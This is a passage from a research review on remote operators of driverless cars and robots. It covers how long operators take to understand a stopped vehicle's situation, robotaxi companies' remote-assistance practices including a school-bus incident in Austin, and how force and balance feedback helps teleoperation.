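Besides the puddle, participants dealt with a parked vehicle that blocked the lane by marking a path around it on a touchscreen. When a road was closed, they chose another route from several that the system proposed. They did each task once on its own and twice while doing a memory task, in which they heard a digit every five seconds and said whether it matched an earlier one.

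| Task | Average time to accept the request | Average time from accepting to finishing | The same, with the harder memory task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the car cross the puddle | 7.1 s | 33.4 s | 34.0 s |
| Mark a path round the parked vehicle | 7.6 s | 50.8 s | 54.3 s |
| Choose another route | 6.4 s | 46.3 s | 54.1 s |

The first column of times shows how long people took to click "Accept". Like a driver's takeover time, it is a poor measure of what they understood. The sum of the first two columns, 41 to 58 s, is the time from the request to the end of the task.

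The memory task probably slowed people more than the table shows, because everyone did the tasks without it first and had more practice by the time it was added. The researchers varied the order of the easier and harder versions, which makes that comparison fairer. The harder version added almost 7 s.

Nick and colleagues, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, used film of real streets. Eighteen people aged 19 to 35 dealt with six scenes recorded on a rainy day, including junctions, narrow streets and roadworks. They answered each request in one of three ways:

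| What the participant did | Average time from accepting the request to submitting the answer |
|---|---|
| Labelled the obstacle as free to pass, a fixed object or a moving object | 28.1 s |
| Drew a path with a pen | 33.6 s |
| Tapped a series of points for the car to follow | 36.3 s |

The differences were not statistically clear. Every participant saw the same six scenes with all three methods, and answered faster as the experiment went on. Some scenes took longer the first time, especially those with pedestrians, cyclists or other vulnerable road users. This may be because unfamiliar scenes take longer to understand, but participants were also still learning to use the pen and the screens.

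Wolf and Diermeyer, at the Technical University of Munich, tested a simpler version online. Their 36 participants guided a car about 50 m through an American neighbourhood by clicking on the road in a series of photographs. They did this twice, with two versions of the display. The first run took 76.7 s on average (median 61.7 s) and the second 64.8 s (median 41.3 s).

The second display showed less information while the car was driving itself, and the researchers suggest that displays should adapt in this way. But the two versions were identical while the participant was guiding the car, and everyone used them in the same order on the same street. A third of the participants noticed no difference between them. Practice therefore more likely explains the faster second run, a possibility Wolf and Diermeyer acknowledge. If so, seeing the scene and using the controls just once cut the typical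 participant's time by about a third.

### How much of that time goes on understanding?

All three experiments report a single time that covers orientation, diagnosis, decision and action. The tasks with the simplest answers come closest to measuring orientation and diagnosis alone. Letting the car cross the puddle took 33.4 s, although the final answer was a button press, and labelling an obstacle in Karlsruhe took 28.1 s.

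In the Karlsruhe experiment, drawing a path took 5.5 s longer than choosing a label, and tapping points took 8.2 s longer. The extra time may not all come from using the pen, because the three methods probably require different levels of understanding. Someone can label a parked van as a fixed object without checking the oncoming lane, but anyone who draws a path round it ought to check. If the methods did require the same understanding, the extra seconds were spent using the pen, and most of the total time was spent on something else.

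In the remaining 28 s, participants had to look over the screens, find the right button and confirm the answer, as well as understand the scene. At the German Aerospace Center, the times also depended partly on the lengths of the video clips, so a longer clip could make people look slower. These figures show at most that participants could usually answer about such a scene within about half a minute. They may have understood it much sooner, or answered without fully understanding it.

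The second possibility is a serious concern for the puddle task, because participants could have pressed the button quickly and correctly without looking at the puddle. The experimenter had guided them all through the three situations in advance, the system suggested what to do, and the puddle was always harmless. In real operation, the operator must notice the rare case where the dark patch is a hole.

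Schrank and colleagues conclude from participants' own ratings, collected with Taylor's rating technique, that the participants had sufficient situation awareness. Endsley's objection to self-ratings therefore applies here too. The average score was about 7.6 without the memory task, on a scale from −5 to 13. With the harder memory task it fell to about 6.0, still above the middle of the scale. Because the formula subtracts the demand on a person's attention, an extra task can lower the score even if the person understands the street just as well.

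The participants were also young, and those in the aerospace experiment were especially comfortable with technology, so other people might take longer. But none of the participants worked as remote operators, and professionals may know better where to look.

A better test would show each person a new scene only once. Researchers could vary how long people watched, as Lu and colleagues did with motorway traffic, and then ask what had stopped the car and whether it was safe to continue. In some scenes, it would not be safe. Researchers could then measure the time spent understanding the scene separately from the time spent using the controls, and identify people who answered quickly but wrongly.

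### Several requests and moving cars

Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) put people under more pressure in *Introducing ROADS* than in the German workplace experiment, where the car waited at the puddle. Twenty-three people aged 18 to 28 guided simulated cars through motorway roadworks. One to four cars needed help at the same moment, and participants had 120 s to get them all through.

The cars were travelling at about 120 km/h when the requests arrived, and each had the next 200 m of its route already planned, enough for 6 s of driving. A car that received no further instructions stopped and waited, which could cause a traffic jam behind it. Each car controlled its own speed and avoided collisions, so a slow operator caused a delay rather than a crash.

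When there were more requests, people failed to resolve more of them and left cars waiting longer. Their average workload rating rose from 5.5 out of 20 with one car to 9.5 with four. They did best when they picked from up to three paths the system offered, and worst when they had to draw the path with a mouse.

In Karlsruhe, people had preferred drawing a path to tapping points. The difference probably comes from the distance. Drawing a path around one obstacle takes a single stroke, but the cars at the roadworks had to cover 600 m. That took at least ten drawn sections at the normal zoom, compared with three chosen paths. An operator who understands the road perfectly well can therefore look slow because of the mouse work.

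Colley and colleagues used no dedicated measure of situation awareness. Their participants also had less to work out than a real operator would. They saw the road from above, there was no network delay, and the roadworks were always the same, except that the researchers sometimes reversed them left to right. The results are useful evidence about how many cars one person can help at once, but provide little evidence about how long that person needs to understand the scene around each car.

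Graf designed and tested two interfaces for the takeover request, both intended to make it easier for an operator to take control of the car. He uses the takeover time measure from research on drivers, so even a clear improvement would not show whether the operator understood the scene sooner or only acted sooner.

Joining a moving car is much riskier if the remote operator has to drive it. Cummings and others, cited by Colley and colleagues, argue that expecting a remote person to take over at high speed within seconds would be unsafe. They would allow a takeover only if the car is travelling below 10 mph or has already pulled over. If an operator needed 30 s to understand the scene, the car would travel 470 m in that time at 35 mph, and 134 m even at 10 mph. According to Wolf and Diermeyer, switching from automated driving to remote control without a safe stop first is still unexplored.

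Remote driving on real roads can be hard even for someone who has followed the whole trip. Hans and Adamy analysed 14,292 km of training drives in Las Vegas, in which remote drivers controlled the car continuously while a safety driver sat inside. The safety driver had to step in 183 times, or once every 78 km on average, because the remote driver had reacted wrongly or not at all. Common problems included braking late for traffic signs, and drivers with less than 200 km of remote driving experience needed help most often.

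These drives took place in daylight and dry weather on streets with speed limits of up to 35 mph, and the drivers got to know the area during training. An operator who joined halfway through a trip would have the same flat picture and lack of motion cues, and would also have to work out what was happening around the car.

Network delay also slows remote operators, although it is short compared with the times in the workplace experiments. *Operating in the Unknown* (Jernberg and Andersson, 2025) describes simulator experiments in which people could manage a delay of 289 ms after a little practice. Eliminating that delay would save a remote driver a fraction of a second per reaction, but the driver would still have to work out why the car had stopped.

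## Observing working operators: rescue robots, robotaxis and delivery robots

In the laboratory, people who helped a stopped car usually answered within about half a minute, but none of them did the job for a living and the researchers had chosen the scenes. Observers have watched experienced people search for victims with rescue robots, and in 2026 seven American companies described how their staff help driverless vehicles. This evidence is closer to real work but less precise, because hardly anyone separately timed how long people took to understand the scene.

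### Rescue robots

A rescue robot goes into a damaged building that is too dangerous for people, and its operator usually sees the inside only through the robot's cameras. In *Where am I?*, Yanco and Drury (2004) observed people using such robots in usability tests and measured how much they knew about the robot's situation. On average, the operators spent 30% of their time solely on working out that situation. Drury, Keyes and Yanco, in *LASSOing HRI*, add that operators stop everything else to do this, even when the search is urgent.

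The 30% is a share of the whole search, so it doesn't show how long each pause lasted. In a 25-minute search, 30% would be seven and a half minutes, which could be fifteen pauses of 30 s or ninety of 5 s. The figure also leaves out anything the operators learned while driving.

Yanco and Drury found that operators knew less about the space behind the robot than about the space in front or at the sides, and did not use the maps the robot drew. The operators also had trouble keeping track of the situation when the robot was driving itself, an example of the out-of-the-loop problem in a slow-moving machine.

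In video from five deployments of search robots, the robots stood still 49% of the time, and about half of the operators' statements were about perceiving or understanding the scene. Operators may have stopped the robots to look around, but the similarity of the two figures doesn't prove this, and five deployments are a very small sample.

For their later experiment, Drury and colleagues gave eight people with search-and-rescue experience 25 minutes to find victims in a test arena. Each person searched with two robots that had different displays, thinking aloud throughout. The researchers compared 192 remarks with video of what the robot was really doing. Adding up the results for both displays shows what the operators most often failed to grasp:

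| What the operator did not know or got wrong | Share of remarks |
|---|---|
| What was around the robot | 22% |
| Where the robot was | 16% |
| The robot's condition or operating mode | 8% |
| How the whole mission was going | 3% |
| What the robot was doing | 2% |

Some operators knew that the robot had stopped but could not work out why. One couldn't see that an obstacle was keeping the robot from turning right. Another insisted that the robot could fit through a hole, unaware that a safety mode was holding it back. The operators' remarks probably understate such problems, since an operator who hasn't noticed an obstacle has no reason to mention it.

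### Seconds in a dead end

Schipani and Messina (2007), in *Maze Hypothesis Development in Assessing Robot Performance During Teleoperation*, measured something close to diagnosis time. At a fire-training academy in Maryland, 14 expert operators, one from each participating manufacturer, drove their robots through an unfamiliar maze with two dead ends. A stopwatch ran from when the front of the robot entered a dead end until it came out again. The researchers treated this as the time the operator needed to realise that the way was blocked and decide how to leave.

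The most common times were about 17 to 19 s. The three robots quickest to leave averaged 7 s and the three slowest averaged 31 s. All of these times include some driving, so the operators must have understood the problem in less time than this. The robots' speed doesn't seem to explain the differences, because one of the three quickest to leave had one of the lowest top speeds in the test.

Schipani and Messina attributed the differences to features of the robots, but each robot had its own operator. Of two robots with the same width, length, weight and top speed, one was in the fastest group and the other in the slowest. This may be because their heights differed, which may have changed the camera's view, or because one operator was better.

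Operators who took longer to leave the dead ends also tended to go the wrong way more often afterwards (a correlation of 0.67), so a long pause did not indicate a careful decision. Most likely, a poor view or an awkward display slowed people down and also misled them. If so, more time would not have helped much without a better view.

The operator of the stopped robot in an unfamiliar room would probably need longer than these experts, who had driven into the dead end themselves and so knew what lay behind the robot. The experts also went through the maze four times, and the averages include runs in which they had already seen the dead ends.

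Scholtz (2004), in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, distinguished the time needed to acquire awareness from the time the whole intervention takes. The data came from trials of an off-road vehicle that drove partly by itself in desert and woodland. Scholtz concluded that one person could control two such vehicles in either terrain. A person could also control one while doing another job, but keeping that person aware of the vehicle's situation would be a problem.

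### Humanoids at the DARPA Robotics Challenge

The American defence research agency DARPA held the finals of its Robotics Challenge in 2015. Boston Engineering (2022) describes the event as easily the largest display of partly autonomous humanoid robots performing standard tasks with remote human operators. Observers who studied how the teams worked at the finals and the earlier trials concluded that success depended on technique and training, on simulating actions before the robot performed them, and on combining data from several sensors.

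Those observations show what successful teams had in common. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because a strong team may do many things well at once. The use of simulation suggests that taking some extra seconds can be worthwhile. An operator who tests a movement on a model of the scene acts later but can discover a mistake before the robot makes it. Operators have less time for this when a robotaxi has stopped in traffic.

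### What robotaxi staff do

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent questions about remote assistance to seven companies that run or test automated vehicles. Among other things, he asked how long it takes, on average and at worst, for a person to start dealing with a vehicle's request.

Interiano (2026) replied for the lorry company Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explaining that its staff give advice when a lorry requests it, for example at an unusual road closure. The other six companies described broadly similar work. Senator Edward J. Markey's staff obtained further details and published their findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The table combines the replies with those findings.

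| Company | What remote staff do | Remote driving | One-way network delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | No | 100 to 140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | No | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited input in unusual situations | No | 200 ms |
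| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car forwards or back | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | No, apart from a 2 mph prompt to clear a lane | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | No | 333 ms at worst |

A Tesla operator can take control only when the car is stationary or barely moving, and can then drive it at no more than 10 mph. These restrictions are about as cautious as the limit Cummings and others proposed, and they let the operator study the scene before the car moves. Waymo's narrower tool lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at a fixed steering angle, and Waymo had never used it outside training.

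Remote assistants often start helping a car without having watched it beforehand. According to Waymo's reply, its agents do not watch particular cars. An agent answers a request, returns to a pool and then receives a request from another vehicle. Tesla's staff likewise connect to a car only when the company's software assigns them to it. Zoox says its staff monitor the fleet but are not in the loop until a car asks for help.

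The companies make up for this by narrowing the task. Motional's car stops and sends some context and a proposed plan for the agent to approve or replace. Zoox's staff can see what the car detects and its planned actions. A Waymo car may send one specific question. An agent who knows the question before looking at the picture has the same advantage as people in most of the brief-glance experiments.

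As the cars improve, the remaining requests for help may become harder. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% now, because its cars have become better at getting round them. The new mix of requests could easily take longer to understand, so a company's average response time could rise even if its cars ask for help less often and its staff are no slower.

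All seven companies train their staff before they handle live requests. Motional's course lasts about 60 days and includes practice on a closed track. May Mobility's trainees start with simulations, then work with real vehicles on private roads, and then work under supervision on public roads. Waymo tests its agents separately on each type of request, partly with recordings of real events, and makes them requalify every six months. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility gives its staff a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. None of the companies reported whether training or rest changes how quickly people understand a scene.

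### How soon they answer

Waymo came closest to answering Markey's question about response times. It wrote that an agent's advice reaches the car, on average, within "a matter of seconds" of the request. That time covers the network delay in both directions and the time the agent takes to review the scene and enter a response. Interactions typically last seconds.

If so, Waymo's agents are probably much faster than the people in the German experiments. That is plausible, because they have practice and many requests are easy. For some, the agent only has to check whether the car is empty or clean. A single average for all requests is therefore a poor estimate of how long an agent needs to understand a confusing junction. The senior staff who deal with collisions, police and towing must often need much longer.

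Waymo also reports that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers. A car may request advice even when it could confidently proceed, and it keeps trying to resolve the request while it waits. This reduces the danger from a slow agent, but it may also make agents look faster than they are. Waymo's average measures the time until advice arrives, so it presumably excludes requests that the car resolves first, and the longer an agent takes, the more likely the car is to resolve the request first.

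As with drivers' takeover times, the average can hide rare delays. If 99 requests take 5 s each and one takes two minutes, the average is only 6.2 s. If the car is blocking a fire engine, the two-minute delay matters more than the average.

Waymo's staffing figures set only an upper limit on how much help its cars need. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars that provides more than 400,000 rides a week. That is 11,760 agent-hours a week, or about 106 s per ride. If each request took 30 s of an agent's time, the agents could handle at most three or four per ride. The true number could be far lower, since agents also spend time waiting for requests, but Waymo has not published it.

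### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a remote assistant gave a Waymo car a wrong answer about a scene that a driver on the spot should have found easy to understand. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the events partly from video, and its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this sequence.

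Just before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended two stop arms, the signs that swing out from the side of a bus. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed the bus, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car set off and drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Nobody crashed, but six vehicles, including the Waymo car, had passed the bus.

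The weather was clear and it was daylight. The question was about as simple as any a remote assistant could get, and it specified exactly what to look for. Still, the agent either failed to see the signals, misread them or pressed the wrong button. The agent may have inferred from the passing cars that the bus wasn't signalling, but the NTSB has not said what the agent saw or how long the reply took.

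Neither the lack of a US driving licence nor an outdated picture from a slow connection seems a likely explanation, though Markey's office asked about both. The agent was in Michigan, and the office's complaint about foreign licences concerns Waymo's staff in the Philippines. The bus was already signalling when the car stopped for it and was still signalling when the car drove past, so a picture that was half a second old should have shown the same lights and stop arms.

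The wrong answer was only part of Waymo's trouble with school buses. Austin's school district had reported several similar incidents since the start of the school year, and Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software. The NTSB was also investigating the other incidents and had not determined a probable cause. Its page on the case still carried the preliminary account from March in September 2026.

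### Can the car reject bad advice?

The companies' main defence is that the vehicle keeps control of the driving. Aurora says that its lorry will follow a suggestion only if it can do so safely, and will pull off the road if nobody responds. Zoox says that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality. Waymo describes a case in which an agent suggested a route and the car waited because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that route. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, confirmed in 2025 that Waymo's programme followed the industry's best practice for remote assistance.

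Markey's office replies that the car in Austin followed unsafe advice. This is a strong objection, because the car had correctly stopped and stayed still until the agent's answer led it to make an illegal manoeuvre.

The two cases are compatible if the car can check some kinds of advice better than others. The car can detect a cyclist in a path that an agent proposes, and wait. It has less to check an answer against when it requests help interpreting a scene, because the request is partly meant to resolve the car's uncertainty. Its sensors could confirm that the lane beside the bus was clear, but a clear lane was not enough to make passing legal. Remote assistants may therefore need to be most reliable on the questions that require understanding. A single wrong answer shows that the safeguard can fail, but is not enough to estimate how often it does.

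Markey's office also criticises the network delays. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. Waymo answers that its agents do not help avoid collisions, so their connection need not be that fast.

Waymo's argument is more convincing for ordinary requests, because the delay on its American and overseas connections differs by only 100 ms, while an agent spends seconds on the scene. The critics make a stronger point when they note that a car that stops for lack of advice must first find a safe place to stop, and may have to do so without help.

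### What the companies left out

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. May Mobility and Waymo called the figures confidential business information, and Aurora said only that the frequency varies. Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. Average response times are also hard to interpret without these figures, because an average over thousands of cleanliness checks and a few blocked junctions isn't comparable to an average over junctions alone.

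The companies probably have much of the necessary data. Waymo records every interaction and judges its agents on correctness and handling time. Motional measures how long its staff take to connect to a car and resolve its request. Tesla audits a selection of sessions every week. None of them published the spread of these times or the share of answers that were wrong. Motional stated that remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near miss, while Waymo and May Mobility declined to describe any such events.

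The records would be much more useful if the companies reported times separately for each type of request, including the slowest one in a hundred, and counted a request as slow even if the car resolved it before the agent replied. The companies could also report errors alongside speed, since agents have some reason to answer quickly when their employer measures handling time, and a quick but wrong "No" about a school bus would look like a good result in the averages.

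Even complete records would mostly show when an agent pressed a button. To find out when agents understood the scene, a company could show its own staff recorded requests in a timed-viewing test, which the German experiments lacked. Waymo already has such recordings for training.

Companies that run pavement delivery robots and household humanoids also rely on remote staff, but they do not appear to have published how long these staff take to understand a scene. A delivery robot usually moves at about walking pace and can stop at once, so its operator should have more time than a remote driver would. For a robot stuck in a living room, the rescue-robot studies are a better guide than the robotaxi figures, because rescue operators also had to find their way around cluttered indoor spaces through a camera. The robot's surroundings were what they most often failed to understand.

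## Force, contact and balance: experiments on what video does not show

A better camera view might have helped the rescue-robot operators. It would help less with a robot that is holding, pushing or standing on something, because video doesn't show forces. An operator who takes over a stopped humanoid may see its hand round a bottle and both its feet on the floor without knowing whether the bottle is about to slip or the robot is about to fall.

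### What the camera hides

Suppose two fingers hold a stiff 0.5 kg bottle by its sides. The friction at each finger can support a weight of at most the grip force times the coefficient of friction. If the coefficient is 0.5, each finger must press with at least 4.9 N to hold the bottle up. The bottle looks the same at 5 N as at 20 N, but at 5 N a slight jolt makes it slip.

A jammed part can also look harmless. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2025) lists faults that include jamming and cross-threading, in which the threads of the bolt and the hole engage wrongly. A jammed bolt stops turning, just as a fully tightened one does, but the robot may still be pushing hard on it, so a part can be under load even when nothing in the video is moving.

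A robot's foot can touch the floor without carrying any weight. If the robot then leans on that foot and the surface gives way, the robot falls.

### One picture, two robots

A robot's centre of mass is the average position of its mass. Its support area is the floor inside a line drawn tightly round its points of contact. A robot standing still on a level floor stays up if its centre of mass is above the support area. If it is moving, whether it stays up also depends on its speed.

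Engineers often model this with an inverted pendulum, a weight on top of a stick that pivots at the floor. João Ramos, who studies humanoid control at the University of Illinois, combines position and speed in one measure:

ξ = x + v/ω, where ω = √(g/h)

Here x is how far the centre of mass is ahead of the ankle, v is its forward speed, h is its height and g is gravity. In this model, if ξ lies beyond the toes, the robot can't stop itself by pressing down with its feet and has to take a step or grab something.

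Suppose a photograph shows two identical robots in exactly the same posture, with their centres of mass 0.8 m above the floor, which makes ω 3.5 per second.

| | Robot at rest | Robot tipping forwards |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of mass ahead of the ankle | 5 cm | 5 cm |
| Forward speed | 0 | 30 cm/s |
| ξ | 5 cm | 13.6 cm |
| Toes ahead of the ankle | 12 cm | 12 cm |
| What happens | It stays up | It falls unless it steps |

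The second robot's centre of mass moves past its toes after about a third of a second, too soon for any remote operator to prevent the fall.

Video at 30 frames a second would show the movement, at 1 cm per frame, but not the weight. Suppose the robot weighs 35 kg and lifts a closed box 50 cm ahead of its ankles. With 5 kg in the box, the combined centre of mass is 10.6 cm ahead of the ankles, just inside the toes. With 8 kg, it is 13.4 cm ahead, and the robot tips unless it leans back. The two cases look identical until the box leaves the table.

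### What force feedback adds

Haptic feedback passes force or touch signals from the robot to the operator. Most of the evidence on it comes from surgical robots, which surgeons operate from a console while watching their instruments through a camera. Several meta-analyses have combined these experiments. *The Effects of Force Feedback on Surgical Task Performance* covers 21 surgical studies. *The Benefits of Haptic Feedback in Telesurgery and other Teleoperation Systems* (Weber and Eichberger, 2015) covers 58 studies from surgery and other fields. *The benefits of haptic feedback in robot assisted surgery and their moderators* (Bergholz, Ferle and Weber, 2023) covers 56 newer surgical studies.

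All three report Hedges' g, the difference between the averages with and without feedback, in standard deviations. At g = 0.8, which counts as large, about 79% of people with feedback would do better than the average person without it. Positive numbers in the table are improvements.

| Analysis | Force | Completion time | Accuracy or success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Effects of Force Feedback on Surgical Task Performance* | Peak 1.09, average 0.82 | −0.05 | Accuracy 0.61 |
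| Weber and Eichberger | Control of force 0.64 to 0.78 | 0.22 | Task performance 0.62 to 0.75 |
| Bergholz and colleagues | Peak 0.69, average 0.83 | 0.83 | Accuracy 1.50, success 0.80 |

The analyses all found that people handle things more gently when they can feel them, but their results differ on how feeling affects time. Bergholz and colleagues think their larger effect reflects better technology and newer procedures. The biggest time saving was in guiding catheters through blood vessels (g = 2.07), where the surgeon has only a poor X-ray or MRI picture to go by.

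With force feedback, only people without surgical training became significantly faster, and experts did not use significantly less force. The earliest of the three analyses found that force feedback helped less when people could see depth. It therefore seems to help most when the picture is poor or the person hasn't learned to interpret it, and both are likely for an operator who takes over without preparation.

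The success rates come closer than the times to measuring understanding, because success in most of those experiments meant pressing on tissue and identifying it correctly. The average benefit was large, but Bergholz and colleagues calculate that the true effect in a comparable new study could be anywhere from −1.36 to 2.96, so with some equipment feedback might make people worse at the task.

In two experiments, people controlled force less well when they couldn't feel what they were handling. In *Impact of a pneumatic surgical robot with haptic feedback function* (Ueda, Miyahara and colleagues, 2023), six people moved grains of puffed rice with a surgical robot, gripping with 2.14 N on average without haptic feedback and 0.63 N with it. In *An Experimental Modular Instrument With a Haptic Feedback Framework for Robotic Surgery* (2026), people trying to reach and hold a set force succeeded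 27% of the time with vision alone and 54% with haptic feedback.

### Judging force by eye

Surgeons learned to work without touch because most robots didn't provide it. They watch how far tissue stretches or dents, and some come to feel force that the robot doesn't transmit. In *Visual clues act as a substitute for haptic feedback in robotic surgery*, Hagen (2008) surveyed 52 people who had used a robot without force feedback. Half of the 34 first-time users and all 10 experts reported feeling force through it.

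Hagen concluded that novices overestimate the importance of real feedback. The survey is weak evidence for this, because a vivid impression of force may still be wrong. The experts themselves blamed one surgical complication on the missing feedback.

*Visualisation ergonomics and robotic surgery* describes a better test, which Meccariello and colleagues gave to 25 surgeons. Without haptic feedback, the surgeons had to say which quarter of a membrane contained a hidden metal clip. Experts were right 67% of the time and the others 37%, while guessing would give 25%. Practice clearly helps people read force from a picture, but the experts still got a third of their answers wrong.

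People also grip harder to avoid dropping things. *Visual cues of soft-tissue behaviour in minimal-invasive and robotic surgery* describes an experiment in which people whose hands had been numbed with anaesthetic still held objects without letting them slip, but used more force. The extra force is harmless to a steel spanner but can break an egg. The same review suggests that forces across the picture are easier to judge than forces towards or away from the camera.

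People can judge force by eye only if something visibly changes shape. They can see roughly how hard a robot's hand is squeezing a cushion, but with a glass they can see almost no sign of the force until the glass breaks.

### Force as a picture, a sound or a buzz

Designers can display force without pushing on the operator's hand. In *Effect of sensory substitution on suture-manipulation forces for robotic surgical systems*, Kitagawa, Dokko and colleagues (2005) showed surgeons the force on a thread as a picture, a sound or both while they tied knots with a robot. All three displays brought the forces closer to those used to tie knots by hand.

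*Effects of visual force feedback on robot-assisted surgical task performance* (Reiley, Akinbiyi and colleagues, 2008) tested a force display laid over the surgeon's video image. Ten surgeons each tied ten knots with the display and ten without. The six who were new to the robot broke fewer threads and pulled less hard with the display. The four experienced surgeons did equally well with or without it, and nobody worked faster with it.

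Commercial robots are starting to give operators direct force feedback. *Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci 5 Force Feedback Evaluated* (Vattikuti Foundation, 2025) reports that novice surgeons used less force when stitching with a da Vinci 5 prototype.

The results are less encouraging for humanoids. In *Evaluating Lightweight Contact Feedback in Dual-Operator Collaborative Humanoid Teleoperation* (Graves, Kong and colleagues, 2026), 32 people worked in pairs, each controlling one humanoid through a headset. The two robots lifted a crate together and turned it over. When a robot's finger touched something, the operator's glove vibrated on the matching finger, or a bell sounded with a pitch that identified the finger. Some attempts had both signals and some had neither.

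All 32 participants ranked the vibration above the bells, which one of them said "felt more like background music than anything else". But the researchers detected no difference in time or failures. The median time was 55.6 s with video alone and 57.6 s with vibration added. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 45% or more, so it may have missed a smaller but useful effect. By contrast, practice over the session roughly halved the time for the harder of the two flips.

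Only 19% of participants agreed that they could tell how much force they were applying. That isn't surprising, because the robots' skin sensors detected which finger was touching and a rough level of contact but didn't measure force. The robots also touched the crate with their wrists and forearms, which had no sensors. Parts other than the hands were touching during 29% of the contact time, and neither the glove nor the bells could signal this.

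### Feeling a robot's balance

An operator can also feel whether the robot is tipping. MIT's *Two-legged robot mimics human balance while running and jumping* describes a system that Ramos and Sangbae Kim published in 2019. The operator wears a vest connected to motors, and a small two-legged robot copies how the operator balances. If the robot starts to tip, the vest pulls the operator in the same direction. When someone hit the robot with a hammer, Ramos felt the jerk and resisted it without thinking. The robot copied his correction and stayed upright.

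This method conveys balance without the operator having to read anything. But Ramos was testing his own system, and he had been moving with the robot before each blow. According to the Illinois News Bureau, the operator and the robot were side by side and connected by wires, so the experiment did not include the delay of a long-distance connection.

Force feedback helped less consistently in another study. Wang and Ramos (2021), in *Dynamic Locomotion Teleoperation of a Wheeled Humanoid Robot Reduced Model*, asked seven people to steer a simulated robot by tilting their bodies. The participants used two styles of control, and the feedback helped each style differently.

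Force feedback can also be too strong for operators to sustain. In *Heavy lifting tasks via haptic teleoperation of a wheeled humanoid* (Purushottam, Yan and colleagues, 2025), operators used a two-wheeled humanoid to lift a 2.5 kg load, about a fifth of the robot's own mass. In one version, they felt the full tipping effect of the load and had to lean back against nearly 200 N. They responded sensibly by drawing the box closer to the robot's body, but couldn't keep up the effort. They consistently preferred the other version, in which the robot leaned back by itself and they felt much less force.

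In these systems, the force the operator feels depends on the mismatch between his movement or posture and the robot's. If he connects while upright and the robot is leaning, he would feel a shove that is partly due to his own posture. To avoid this, he would have to match the robot first, which takes time. Pagliara and colleagues handle a similar problem by having the operator line up a hand-held stylus with the robot's tool before taking control.

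### Reading the state or probing for it

A robot with the right sensors can detect some hidden states. Others depend on how the world will respond, so the operator or the robot has to move something to find out.

| Hidden state | What sensors could show at once | What may need a test movement |
|---|---|---|
| Grip | The force at each finger | How close the object is to slipping |
| Jammed part | The force and torque on the tool | Which way the part will come free |
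| Foot on the floor | The load on each foot | Whether the floor would take more weight |
| Balance | Tilt, speed and centre of pressure | The weight of something not yet lifted |

Pagliara and colleagues describe a system that plots forces and tightening torques in real time beside the camera picture and a 3D model. The operator has to approve each step before the robot starts the next. They tested it with misaligned parts, a wrong estimate of the bolt's position and a broken bolt driver, and report that it improved fault detection and awareness. Their operator had supervised each step, though. Someone who joined after the fault would see the same torque curve but might not know what a normal one looks like.

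Checking something by touch can take longer than looking at it. In *Effects of Wrist-Worn Haptic Feedback on Force Accuracy and Task Speed* (2025), people who pressed on a surface through a robot generally moved more slowly when they had haptic feedback, perhaps because they took time to confirm the force. In *ViHaTeleop* (2026), nine people did six handling tasks, and haptic feedback raised the success rate on every one, by 2 to 16 percentage points. It cut the time to move an egg from 27.1 to 23.6 s, but passing an object from one hand to the other took 40% longer. None of these experiments measured how long an operator who has just taken control needs to discover that a part is jammed or a grip is weak.

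A test movement can also cause the accident the operator is trying to avoid. An operator who loosens a grip to check for spare force may drop the object. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how small errors in two-armed tasks build up into jams that nobody can undo without resetting the task.

Zhou and colleagues' system warns the operator through the hands. They recorded people succeeding and failing at a task, and labelled every moment of a successful attempt +1 and every moment of a failed one −1. From these recordings, software learned to score how likely a movement is to lead to success. While the score stays above a threshold, the operator moves freely. If it drops below, the control arm pushes gently towards a safer movement, but the operator can resist the push. They report higher success and lower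 workload than with ordinary remote control.

Such a push could keep a new operator from trying something dangerous, but he wouldn't learn from it what is wrong. A low score can mean that the movement resembles past failures, or just that it is unlike anything in the successful recordings.

### Can the robot hold still while the person thinks?

A robot's own controllers can keep its balance and limit its force many times a second, which would leave the operator free to study the scene. The survey *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (2023) describes systems in which a person moves the arms while a separate controller balances the legs. In *HuMiT* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the operator's headset sends only the body's height and velocity and the positions and angles of the wrists and ankles. A learned controller computes what all 29 joints should do. If Pagliara's robot loses its connection,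 it keeps to the last command it received while yielding to contact.

This is a good reply to the worry that a humanoid will fall before its operator understands anything. It works less well when the controller also lacks the information that the operator is missing. For example, the automatic lean in Purushottam's experiment relied on knowing the load's mass in advance to within 10%.

A robot may also be able to hold still for only a limited time, because a motor that holds up a load keeps heating and a jammed part stays under strain. The humanoids in the crate experiment knelt with their shins strapped down, so they didn't have to balance, but they still needed liquid-cooled units to limit heating in their shoulder motors.

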